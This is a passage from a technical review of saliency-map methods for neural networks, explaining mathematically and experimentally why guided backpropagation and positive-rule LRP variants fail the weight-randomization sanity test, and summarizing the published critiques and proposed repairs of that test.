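The right-hand side doesn't depend on the class. Each patch keeps its pattern, and if all patches have the same length $\|y\|$, the overlapping patches add up to the original image. In a photograph the lengths differ, so even the ideal map would restore shapes better than it restores differences in brightness between regions. For the gradient, the average of $v$ is zero, and for DeconvNet the average of $w$ is zero, so both produce random noise.

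However, DeconvNet maps of real networks are not noise. Nie and colleagues attribute this to max-pooling, a step in many networks that keeps only the largest value in each small window. The largest value usually comes from a filter that responded to its patch, so max-pooling has roughly the same effect as the condition that DeconvNet leaves out. The effect differs when a window holds several positive values or none, which may explain the odd texture of DeconvNet maps.

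Experiments on a photograph of a tabby cat agreed with the theory. In a random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, guided backpropagation gave a recognisable cat and the other two methods gave noise. With max-pooling added, DeconvNet showed the cat too. In a random VGG-16, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the cat in fine detail.

In a random network with 4,096 hidden units that each connect to every pixel, even guided backpropagation gave noise. The number of filters needed for a clear picture grows with the size of the patch, and here the patch is the whole photograph, which has 150,528 values. For patches of 3 by 3 colour pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters would bring the error below 0.1. When they shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and used 70,000 fully connected units, the picture was still worse than one from a convolutional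 network with 64 filters. These maps therefore look so good partly because the filters are small.

### Partial redrawing in trained networks

Training makes the weights depend on each other, so the proof no longer applies directly. The filters in the first layer of a trained network mostly respond to edges. A patch of plain sky activates few of them, so it disappears from the map, and higher layers remove more patches. The resulting map is a partial copy of the image that looks like the output of an edge detector with some of the background removed.

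Nie and colleagues argue that the class has almost no influence on which patches remain. Their theoretical argument is weak. They picked two units at random from the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, found that their weights had very similar histograms, and concluded that all units in that layer would send back nearly the same picture. But two units can have identical histograms and still have their large weights on completely different inputs.

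The experiments are more convincing. For each of 10,000 photographs, Nie and colleagues drew maps for two randomly chosen classes. On average, the two gradient maps differed far more than the two guided backpropagation maps or the two DeconvNet maps, both in a VGG-16 with random weights and in a trained one. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

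They then mixed trained and random layers. Random weights in the fully connected layers at the top barely changed the guided backpropagation map. Random weights in only the first convolutional layer blurred it, and random weights in only one layer of the third convolutional block brought back much of the background. Guided backpropagation therefore depends mostly on the weights in the lower layers.

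This contradicts part of the 2018 randomization results, in which the guided backpropagation maps did not change even after every layer was random. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report confirming a bug in the 2018 code that kept guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when early layers were randomized. The failure in the upper layers doesn't depend on that code, because Nie and colleagues found it independently and Adebayo and colleagues found it again in their 2020 tests on VGG-16. But guided backpropagation does not ignore everything the network has learned.

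The theory also doesn't need normally distributed weights. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove a similar result for any random filters that favour no direction. They compared three kinds of random weights in VGG-16, using cosine similarity to measure how closely each map matched the image. Maps from filters of equal length spread evenly over all directions matched about as closely as maps from normally distributed filters. Drawing each weight separately from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, which favours some directions, made the match clearly worse and distorted the colours.

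The theory's extension to deeper networks requires filters of equal length at right angles to each other. This is nearly true of random filters in a large layer, but measurements showed that the filters of the trained VGG-16 overlap and vary in length. The trained network's maps matched the image less closely than those of a random network, as the theory predicts.

Zheng and colleagues view these maps more favorably than Nie and colleagues do. They argue that the maps show which information from the image the network uses, and that critics misread them as scores of importance. The maps do seem to show which parts of the image the lower layers preserve, but a network can pass information to higher layers without using it for a particular decision. If the lower layers respond to the edges of a hospital tag, guided backpropagation may highlight the tag whether or not the final layers use it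 to predict pneumonia.

### How positive numbers erase the class

Several other methods have this problem because of how they divide relevance between units. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 to pass back, and its inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2 to its total. The basic LRP rule divides each contribution by their sum, 2, so the inputs get 1.5, 0.5 and −1. The positive rule, or $z^+$ rule, drops the negative contribution and divides the others by their sum, 4, so the inputs get 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and a common variant of LRP (LRP-α1β0) use the positive rule.

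The shares for a whole layer form a matrix $Z$, which under the positive rule has no negative entries. The map comes from multiplying these matrices:

$$E(x) = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r$$

Here $Z_1$ belongs to the layer nearest the image, and $r$ contains the score of the chosen class and zeros for all the others. The matrices depend on the image and the weights but not on the chosen class, so the class affects the map only through $r$.

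Sixt and colleagues proved that, with some exceptions, a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix as the number of matrices grows. A rank-1 matrix has the form $c\gamma^T$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are vectors. Multiplying it by any vector $r$ gives $c\,(\gamma^T r)$, which is always $c$ times a number. Programs usually rescale a map before displaying it, which removes that number, so every class gets the same picture.

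A matrix with two rows and two columns already shows the effect:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the starting vector (1, 0) stand for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and multiply each by $M$ several times.

| Multiplications | Cat | Dog | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 1 | (0.600, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.700) | 33.7° |
| 2 | (0.480, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.610) | 10.5° |
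| 3 | (0.444, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.583) | 3.2° |
| 5 | (0.430, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.572) | 0.3° |

Each multiplication replaces a vector's two numbers with weighted averages of them, which are closer together. After five multiplications, the dog vector is longer than the cat vector but points in almost the same direction. Rescaling each vector so that its larger number is 1 gives (1, 0.994) and (0.996, 1), which would look the same in a heat map.

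Negative numbers can prevent this convergence. If the 0.4 in $M$ becomes −0.4, the two vectors are still 75° apart after five multiplications. But a few small negative numbers aren't always enough. In simulations by Sixt and colleagues, products of matrices with a weak negative part still converged.

In a real network every layer has its own matrix, and the direction that remains depends mainly on the matrices nearest the image. Maps of different photographs therefore still differ, and the weights of the lower layers still affect them. In their 2018 workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues guessed that saliency maps mostly reflect the features computed in the lower layers. The convergence theorem gives a precise reason for this in methods that use the positive rule.

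The theorem is about a product of infinitely many matrices, and VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights, but convergence can be fast. When Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices modelled on the layers of VGG-16, all the columns pointed the same way after seven multiplications, to within the computer's precision.

The theorem is harder to apply to convolutional layers because it excludes matrices with a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. Units far apart in a convolutional layer receive input from entirely different places, so their columns can be at right angles. Convergence then happens first at each position separately. The upper layers can still make one region of the map brighter than another, but they have less and less influence on the details within a region.

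### Which methods converge

To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance scores at an upper layer with random numbers and used the method to propagate them back towards the image. They repeated this with five sets of random numbers per image and compared the results by cosine similarity at each position in the convolutional layers. A similarity of 1 means that the upper scores affect only the overall strength and sign of the lower ones. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for small photographs, using 200 images for each.

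| Method | Converges? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-α1β0, Deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation | Yes | Theorem |
| PatternNet | Yes | Mathematical argument and measurement |
| PatternAttribution | Yes, more slowly | Measurement |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Yes | Measurement |
| LRP with some weight on negative contributions (α2β1) | Yes | Measurement |
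| LRP with more weight on them (α5β4) | Less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 | Measurement |
| Basic LRP | No | Equal to gradient times input in simple ReLU networks |
| DeepLIFT | No | Measurement |

Most of the converging methods reached a similarity of at least 0.99. For LRP-α1β0, the median similarity was within one millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network. The converging methods' maps also hardly depended on the class being explained. When the researchers explained a random class instead of the correct one, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for these methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

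PatternNet replaces a layer's weights with patterns estimated from the signals the layer receives, and PatternAttribution multiplies the weights by those patterns. The patterns are all biased towards the direction in which the signals vary most. In almost every layer of VGG-16, that direction was more than six times as strong as the next one in the pattern matrix. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that PatternAttribution must converge, and they had only one set of patterns to measure.

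Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad (a method that discards all but the largest contributions) fall outside the theorem. Their matrices contain negative weights, and they apply an extra ReLU on the backward pass, so the calculation is no longer just a chain of multiplications. Sixt and colleagues treat this as a different kind of failure and cite Nie and colleagues for the explanation. Zheng and colleagues found similar behaviour in a different test on VGG-16. They started the backward pass from only the largest tenth of a layer's active units, then from only the smallest tenth. The two maps differed noticeably when the pass started from a low layer, but for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the positive rule, the difference disappeared when it started from a high layer.

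DeepLIFT is the only modified backpropagation method besides basic LRP that doesn't converge. It compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image, such as a blurred copy. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight turns a negative contribution into a positive one, so the two keep mixing. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. Because nothing else in the method changed, this is the best evidence in their paper that the lack of mixing between positive and negative contributions causes convergence.

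When Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer, the class score sometimes became negative, which flipped the sign of the whole LRP-α1β0 or Deep Taylor map. A signed rank correlation would then have been −1, hiding the convergence by making the map seem completely changed. Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared the original map with an inverted copy of the new one and kept the higher SSIM.

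Attempts to repair these methods have mostly left the underlying problem in place. One version of LRP uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a positive-weighted rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, its maps do respond when the upper layers change, but mainly by making whole regions brighter or darker, because the details still converge in the convolutional layers. On ResNet-50, the problem remains across the whole image, because the last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, and a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix information from the entire grid. Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. This increases the visible difference between classes by magnifying the small difference left after two almost identical maps cancel.

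Zheng and colleagues object that the convergence theorem implies that no change to the upper layers would affect the maps. When they deleted most of the upper weights instead of randomizing them, keeping for instance only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, the maps lost much of their content. They conclude that the maps survive randomization because random weights, unlike zeroed ones, still let the backward pass line up with the image. That may well be right for guided backpropagation. But the experiment is less of a problem for Sixt and colleagues' theorem than it seems, because deleting most of the weights can easily produce the columns of zeros that the theorem excludes.

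Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that some similarity after randomization is not a fault, because even a faithful map should keep some structure while the lower layers are intact. But their argument doesn't justify nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog in the same trained network.

### Edges from a single filter

Even the true gradient can look like an edge detector in a very simple network. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this in their main 2018 paper with one filter of 3 by 3 weights, a ReLU at each position and an output that adds up all the results:

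$$f(x) = \sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

where $w * x$ means the filter applied at every position. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at position $(i, j)$ is active and 0 if it isn't. A pixel affects only the nine positions around it, so its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p,\,q \,\in\, \{-1,\,0,\,1\}} w_{pq}\; a_{i+p,\,j+q}$$

In this formula, the brightness of the image affects the gradient only by determining which ReLUs are active. Every pixel in an evenly lit area has the same gradient because all the ReLUs there are in the same state. The gradient varies from pixel to pixel near an edge, where some ReLUs are active and others aren't.

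A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Let the brightness be 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, continuing with 1s to the left and 5s to the right. At each position, an arbitrary filter adds the pixel there to the next one and subtracts three times the previous one. In the even areas the total is −1 or −5, so the ReLUs are inactive. Only the two positions at the edge have positive totals, 3 and 7. The gradient for the six pixels is

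$$(0,\; -3,\; -2,\; 2,\; 1,\; 0)$$

The map marks only the edge, although nobody trained the filter to find edges. Reversing all the filter's signs gives the gradient (1, −2, −1, 3, 2, 1), which is constant in the even areas and different at the edge.

Edges don't always show up in the gradient. If all the weights in the filter are positive, every ReLU is active wherever the image isn't black, so the gradient is the same everywhere. An edge can also be too faint to switch any ReLU on or off. But a random filter with nine weights almost always has both positive and negative ones, so strong edges usually show up.

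This result is compatible with Nie and colleagues' finding that the gradient of a random network is noise, because the two networks have different final layers. Nie and colleagues give each filter's output a random positive or negative weight, so the edge patterns from many filters largely cancel. In the one-filter network, every output has a weight of +1, so nothing cancels. Guided backpropagation also equals the gradient in that network, because the backward pass contains no negative values. The derivation is therefore more informative about guided backpropagation than about the gradient of a real classifier. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps a similar principle applies" in deeper networks.

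Convolution also doesn't make the gradient insensitive to the weights. In the example, reversing the filter left the edge in the same place but changed every score. Convolution can explain why maps from different networks mark the same places, but a map stays the same after randomization only if something else removes the differences in the scores.

### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input gives pixel $i$ the score $x_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient. Suppose that randomization has made the gradient pure noise, with the same distribution at every pixel. The average size of the score is then

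$$\mathbb{E}\,|x_i g_i| = |x_i| \cdot \mathbb{E}\,|g_i|$$

The second factor, the average size of the gradient, is the same at every pixel, so on average the map is a copy of the image. A pixel with the value 0.8 scores on average eight times as high as one with the value 0.1, whatever the weights are. Single pixels vary widely, but the eye averages over neighbouring pixels and sees the shape. If the pixel values are positive, the signs come entirely from the gradient. This is why the 2018 maps still looked like a bird after randomization, while their rank correlation, computed with the signs kept, fell to zero.

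Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same effect. With a white baseline, white areas go blank and dark areas stand out, but the outline of the object remains. Basic LRP also has this problem in networks where it equals gradient times input.

In a trained network the gradient has structure. It may be much larger on the bird than on the sky, and the map then mixes the shape of the image with real information about the model. Anyone who has the image can recover the gradient at every nonzero pixel by dividing the map by the image, but no such step can recover the information that the positive rule averages out.

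A viewer who sees only the heat map doesn't do this division, and so can misjudge a spurious signal. For example, a white hospital tag has the highest pixel values on the X-ray, so gradient times input will highlight it even if the gradient there is no larger than elsewhere. A bright tag on the map is therefore poor evidence that the model depends on the tag.

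## What the weight randomization test can and cannot show

Guided backpropagation and the LRP variants that use the positive rule did worst in the weight randomization test, for known mathematical reasons. Researchers still disagree about the test itself. Critics have shown that a sound saliency method can produce much the same map after randomization, and that a worthless method can pass. Most of these objections are valid, but they do little to defend the methods that did worst.

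Many people in this dispute have their own method to defend. Sundararajan and Taly helped invent Integrated Gradients. Kim, who co-wrote both 2018 papers on randomization, also worked on SmoothGrad. At least four of the six people who wrote the most detailed critique (Binder and colleagues) also co-wrote the paper that introduced LRP. The arguments are mostly proofs and repeatable experiments, so this isn't a serious problem, but each group's results tend to favour its own method.

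### Signs and shared zeros

The 2018 workshop paper found that Integrated Gradients maps of handwritten digits kept a rank correlation of nearly 1 with the originals as the researchers randomized the network's weights. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, traced this to the researchers' decisions to drop the signs of the scores and include the black pixels in the analysis.

With a black baseline, black pixels score zero in both maps, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Without signs, these shared zeros alone produce a high correlation. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated. In a large image, the Spearman correlation is then

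$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

This gives 0.86 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $p = 0.8$. Two maps that share only their black pixels would therefore score as almost identical.

A hypothetical four-pixel image shows both effects. Its saliency map is (0, 0, 6, −5) for the trained network and (0, 0, −3, 10) after randomization. In the table, rank 1 is the lowest score, and tied pixels each get the average of their ranks.

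| Comparison | Ranks, trained | Ranks, randomized | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels, with signs | 2.5, 2.5, 4, 1 | 2.5, 2.5, 1, 4 | −1 |
| All pixels, without signs | 1.5, 1.5, 4, 3 | 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4 | 0.78 |
| Nonzero pixels, without signs | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | −1 |

Randomization has reversed everything that could change, yet the second row gives a correlation of 0.78.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 MNIST images. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. When they ignored the signs and used only the nonzero pixels, it dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4. It stayed above zero because both maps are still multiplied by the same image. Multiplying an image by two unrelated random vectors gave products with an average correlation of 0.424, so unrelated gradients should also give a correlation of about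 0.4.

They also drew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colours. Parts of an 8 switched from positive to negative as the weights became random. The trained network's maps marked whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed.

Adebayo and colleagues responded in their longer 2018 paper by reporting the rank correlation with and without the signs. They also kept the signs when they computed SSIM and the HOG measure for the ImageNet maps, and still found that the outline of the bird survived. Their main reply is that people look at the picture rather than the numbers. A viewer can't see that the scores no longer add up to the old output, since programs rescale maps before displaying them.

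Sundararajan and Taly accept part of this. They write that researchers need to study how to draw the maps, and they say they have not shown Integrated Gradients to be trustworthy. The two sides now mostly agree about the facts. The high correlations on MNIST are an artefact and shouldn't count against Integrated Gradients. The outline that remains in maps of photographs after the weights are randomized is a real problem for anyone who judges the map by eye. Shared black pixels explain much less of this outline than of the MNIST correlations, because most photographs contain few black pixels.

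### When both maps are right

The maps of a trained and a random network may also agree because both are correct. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map of the trained network should highlight the digit, and a good map of a random network might well do the same. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that such agreement is not evidence against the saliency method.

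They describe the problem in the language of causal inference. A task, meaning a set of images with their labels, determines what the trained network learns. It also determines which images the researchers use to compare maps. The task is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of the network on the map. To correct for it, they average over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)\,\big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]$$

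Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map for a network with random weights. The 2018 test is the special case that uses only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

In their simplest artificial task, each digit loses its bottom half with probability one half, and the network has to tell whole digits from damaged ones. Suppose this task and ordinary MNIST are equally likely. A whole digit is then twice as likely to come from ordinary MNIST, so the weights in the formula are two thirds for ordinary MNIST and one third for the half-digit task. For guided backpropagation, the difference between the maps is close to zero on the ordinary task but large on the half-digit task, so the weighted sum is not zero.

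In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to recognise what was added and another to recognise the digit, both to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and plain gradient maps both highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

In the more interesting experiment, which used photographs, they put two small pictures side by side in random order. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso and bananas, and the other from a group that included baboons and payphones. The correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, until its accuracy was about 77%. In the examples they show, both saliency methods then highlighted only the relevant picture. The maps highlighted both pictures for a random network and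 for the same network before fine-tuning.

These results show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but not that it responds enough. The evidence is a set of example maps with no measure of similarity, and every layer of the random networks was random. Guided backpropagation depends on the weights in the lower layers, so its maps should change when those layers are random too. The upper layers can also make whole regions of a map brighter or darker, which might account for the espresso. Neither result contradicts the finding that randomizing only the upper layers leaves the details of the map almost unchanged.

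The causal argument also works better for MNIST than for ImageNet. A bird photograph includes branches and sky, and after the top layer is randomized there is no reason for the "junco" score to depend on the bird. Yona and Greenfeld suggest that ImageNet may have the same problem because its photographs usually show one object in the middle. This is plausible, but it can't explain why a trained network's maps for two different classes look alike.

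Yona and Greenfeld agree with the principle behind the test, that nobody should debug a model with a method that ignores it. But they argue that if both guided backpropagation and the gradient pass on a suitable task, the test may be too easy to help anyone choose between them.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that the same method can fail the test on images and pass it on text. They computed Integrated Gradients for an Inception network with and without the final multiplication by the input. After randomization, leaving out the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM, and those maps looked random from the third step on. The rank correlation with signs was near zero for both versions, so most of the visible similarity came from the multiplication.

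They then tried BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. The maps changed completely with or without the multiplication, and the median cosine similarity between old and new maps was close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum of the scores of those numbers. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, and the lists contain no recognisable outline.

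These experiments were small, with one main example and a check on ten, but the explanation fits the weather forecasts, where Lucatelli and colleagues saw Integrated Gradients pass. A result for this method on photographs shouldn't be assumed to hold for other kinds of data. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing the map both with and without the multiplication, which takes little extra computation and shows how much of the map is just the input.

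### Noise scores well

Binder and colleagues object to how researchers measure the change in a map. For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same place in two maps, SSIM is

$$\frac{C_1 + 2 m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{C_2 + 2 s_{AB}}{C_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where $m$ is the average score in a patch, $v$ the variance, $s_{AB}$ the covariance between the patches, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ small constants. They proved that, among maps whose covariance is not negative, SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Its value is then at most

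$$\frac{C_2}{C_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

With the common $C_2$ value of 0.0009 and variances of 0.05, this limit is 0.009. Maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance, so they get practically the best possible result in the weight randomization test. In a supplement, Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and mean squared difference, so switching to another common measure doesn't solve the problem.

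A program could use the network's weights only to seed a random number generator, then fill the map with random numbers. Changing a single weight would change the whole map, so the program would depend on the weights as strongly as any program could. It would pass the test perfectly, even though its maps would be worthless as explanations of the network.

The gradients of deep ReLU networks also look a lot like noise. Binder and colleagues conclude that the gradient's low similarity scores may come partly from this noise and partly from its sensitivity to what the network has learned, and the test can't separate the two. This is a good reason not to assume that the method with the lowest score is the best. But noise can only make a method look more sensitive than it is, so it can't explain why guided backpropagation fails.

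### Much of the network survives

Binder and colleagues have a different argument for the methods that fail. The cascading test starts at the top, so in its early steps the lower layers are still as trained. Write the network as

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi$ stands for the trained lower layers and $g$ for the random layers above them. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, then $f$ cannot respond to it either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map must give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization. Some similarity is therefore correct, and a method could only remove it by becoming less faithful.

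They illustrated this with LRP on VGG-16, keeping the weights up to layer 12 and randomizing the rest with five sets of random numbers. Both before and after randomization, the surface of a lake and the grass on a golf course had low scores, while the outlines of a fish and a golf ball had high scores, positive or negative. A map of the activity at layer 12 already showed much of this pattern.

Strong signals also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit receives one group of inputs that are all at least $K$ times as large as those in another group, and its weights are random with an average of zero. If the large inputs add up to a positive total, the chance that the small inputs add up to more is at most

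$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\text{number of small inputs}}{\text{number of large inputs}}}$$

For $K = 5$, this is about 6% when the groups are of equal size and 17% when there are nine times as many small inputs as large ones. Parts of the image that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the map, even though the layers above are random. The theorem covers only a single unit, but the VGG-16 maps look as it predicts.

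Skip connections make the problem worse. In a ResNet, the signal can bypass a group of layers and rejoin the main path later. Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the top of a ResNet-34 and compared the scores for all 1,000 classes before and after. The scores were still clearly correlated, because much of the signal had gone around the random layer. The LRP map also barely changed. When they split the map by path, the part from the skip connection was almost the same as before, and the weaker part from the random layer had changed a lot. The network was still doing nearly the same thing, so the map was right to stay stable.

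This objection is strong when researchers randomize a single layer and expect a different map. It is weaker for the cascading version of the test, and weakest at the last step, when no trained layers are left. It also doesn't justify every kind of similarity between maps. The lower layers determine which areas stay blank and roughly which areas stand out, but a random top layer should still change which features count for a class and which count against it. Binder and colleagues say the problem is worst when researchers drop the signs from the maps.

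Later papers haven't always applied the argument correctly. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM on the grounds that activation patterns survive randomization. But surviving patterns would also affect rank correlation, which the paper does report. The comparison also comes after full randomization, when no trained layers remain to preserve them.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, applied the cascading test to 40 images of apple plants. The table shows the average rank correlation with the original maps.

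| Randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| And the next group of blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The study concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because simple image structure determines much of its map, but the numbers don't really support that explanation. Randomizing the whole network leaves image structure intact, yet the correlation fell to 0.26. The similarity in the first two rows must come mostly from trained layers that the researchers hadn't yet randomized, as Binder and colleagues predict. The study is still right to be careful with SmoothGrad, since the method's maps seem to depend little on the final classifier.

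### Occlusion tests disagree

A conflict with another kind of test prompted this critique. If a map is right about which parts of an image matter, hiding those parts should lower the class score quickly. For three networks, Binder and colleagues took the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and replaced them one after another with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although they had done worse in the randomization test.

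Binder and colleagues point out that hiding patches creates unnatural images, and that the result can depend on how they are hidden. They still prefer this approach because it examines the network that people will use. In their view, nobody is interested in a network with random upper layers, so it isn't clear what practical question the randomization test answers.

People use saliency maps to find out whether something is wrong with a model, so the maps must be able to differ between a faulty model and a sound one. Randomized weights are a crude fault, but a method that misses them may also miss subtler faults.

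The occlusion result is also less favourable to guided backpropagation than it looks. Blurring mainly removes edges and texture. A map that marks edges will pick the patches where blurring removes the most detail, and in ImageNet those patches are often on the object. An ordinary edge detector might therefore do well in this test without using the network. The comparison didn't include one, so it can't show how much of guided backpropagation's advantage comes from the model. It does show that noisy gradient maps are poor at picking the patches a network needs, a weakness that a good result in the randomization test can hide.

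### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the test. Weber and Lapuschkin, two of the four authors, also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues.

Smooth MPRT (the name comes from "model parameter randomisation test") tries to remove the advantage of noise. It adds slight noise to the input 50 times, averages the maps for the trained network, does the same for the randomized network, and compares the two averages:

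$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \text{SSIM}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x_i; f),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x_i; \hat f)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the trained network, $\hat f$ the randomized one and $N = 50$. As Hedström and colleagues expected, the gradient methods did worse in this version, with a much higher SSIM, while the scores for guided backpropagation and LRP with the positive rule barely changed. But the largest gap between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Hedström and colleagues present these results as support for the argument about noise, but the results could just as well count against it. If noise were the main reason for the gap, averaging 50 maps should have closed more than about a tenth of it.

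The other version, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins by size and calculates the entropy

$$\xi = -\sum_{b} p_b \log p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of pixels in bin $b$. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after the whole network becomes random:

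$$q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ and $\hat e$ are the old and new maps. With four bins instead of 100, a map with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94. If randomization spreads the scores evenly, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the result is 0.47. The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so its map should be more disordered.

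Comparing entropy before and after randomization handles pure noise well, because noise is equally disordered both times and the result is about zero. However, entropy ignores where the scores are in the image. If randomization moves every highlight from the bird to the sky, the bin counts stay the same and the result is still zero. A rise in entropy therefore proves that the map changed, but the lack of a rise doesn't prove that it stayed the same.

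Hedström and colleagues ranked ten methods and a control of random maps on two ImageNet networks and on small networks for digits and clothing. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best in every setting. The random maps ranked lower than in the original test, which is an improvement, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or basic LRP ranked slightly below them.

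At the suggestion of Binder and colleagues, they also randomized the layers from the bottom up. Whichever end they started from, accuracy fell to chance after they had randomized one layer. The maps from all the saliency methods changed more under bottom-up randomization. Even guided backpropagation and LRP with the positive rule responded clearly, as expected, since these methods depend on the lower layers. Bottom-up randomization avoids the problem of inherited structure, but it also hides the defect that the original test revealed, that the maps from these methods ignore the upper layers.

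To compare the tests, Hedström and colleagues disturbed the images and the networks slightly, and then severely. A reliable test's scores and rankings should stay similar after a slight disturbance and change after a severe one. On their scale from 0 to 1, the original test averages 0.61 over 16 combinations of data, network and methods, compared with 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient one. Each new version scores higher than the original in 12 of the 16. The gains are small, and none of the tests is very reliable by this standard.

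Other researchers have started to use the efficient version, for example in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a comparison of saliency methods on satellite and aerial images. That study also compares the maps for two different classes in the same trained network, which directly detects methods whose maps ignore the class. This check needs no random network, so the objections about unnatural models and surviving layers don't apply.

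### A method built to pass

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, instead changed the saliency method to suit the test. Their method calculates gradient times input for every class. A pixel with a positive score for the chosen class stays in the map only if it doesn't score higher for any other class, and a pixel with a negative score stays only if it doesn't score lower for any other class. The method sets all other pixels to zero. This is meant to remove pixels that support many classes, such as sharp edges that have little to do with the decision.

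On VGG-19, the gradient times input map still showed a bird after Gupta and Arora randomized the layers. Their new map, which adds competition between classes, went almost blank when they randomized any layer, even just the top one. Adding the same competition to LRP maps of VGG-16 also removed much of the bird.

Gupta and Arora explain that when the gradients are random, each of $k$ classes is equally likely to win a pixel, so a pixel stays in the map with probability $1/k$. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 99.9% of the map disappears. The method passes the test largely because of this, and would pass whether or not the trained network's map was any good.

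Passing the test proves little, because an even simpler method passes with a map that contains no information about which parts of the image the network used. The method rescales the output of an edge detector so that its pixels add up to 1, then multiplies it by the class score. The scores in the map therefore add up to the class score, which is the property Gupta and Arora require before adding competition. In the trained network, the predicted class has the highest score, so competition keeps every pixel and the map shows all the edges. After randomization, the same class is very unlikely to have the highest or lowest of the 1,000 class scores, so competition removes every pixel and the map goes blank.

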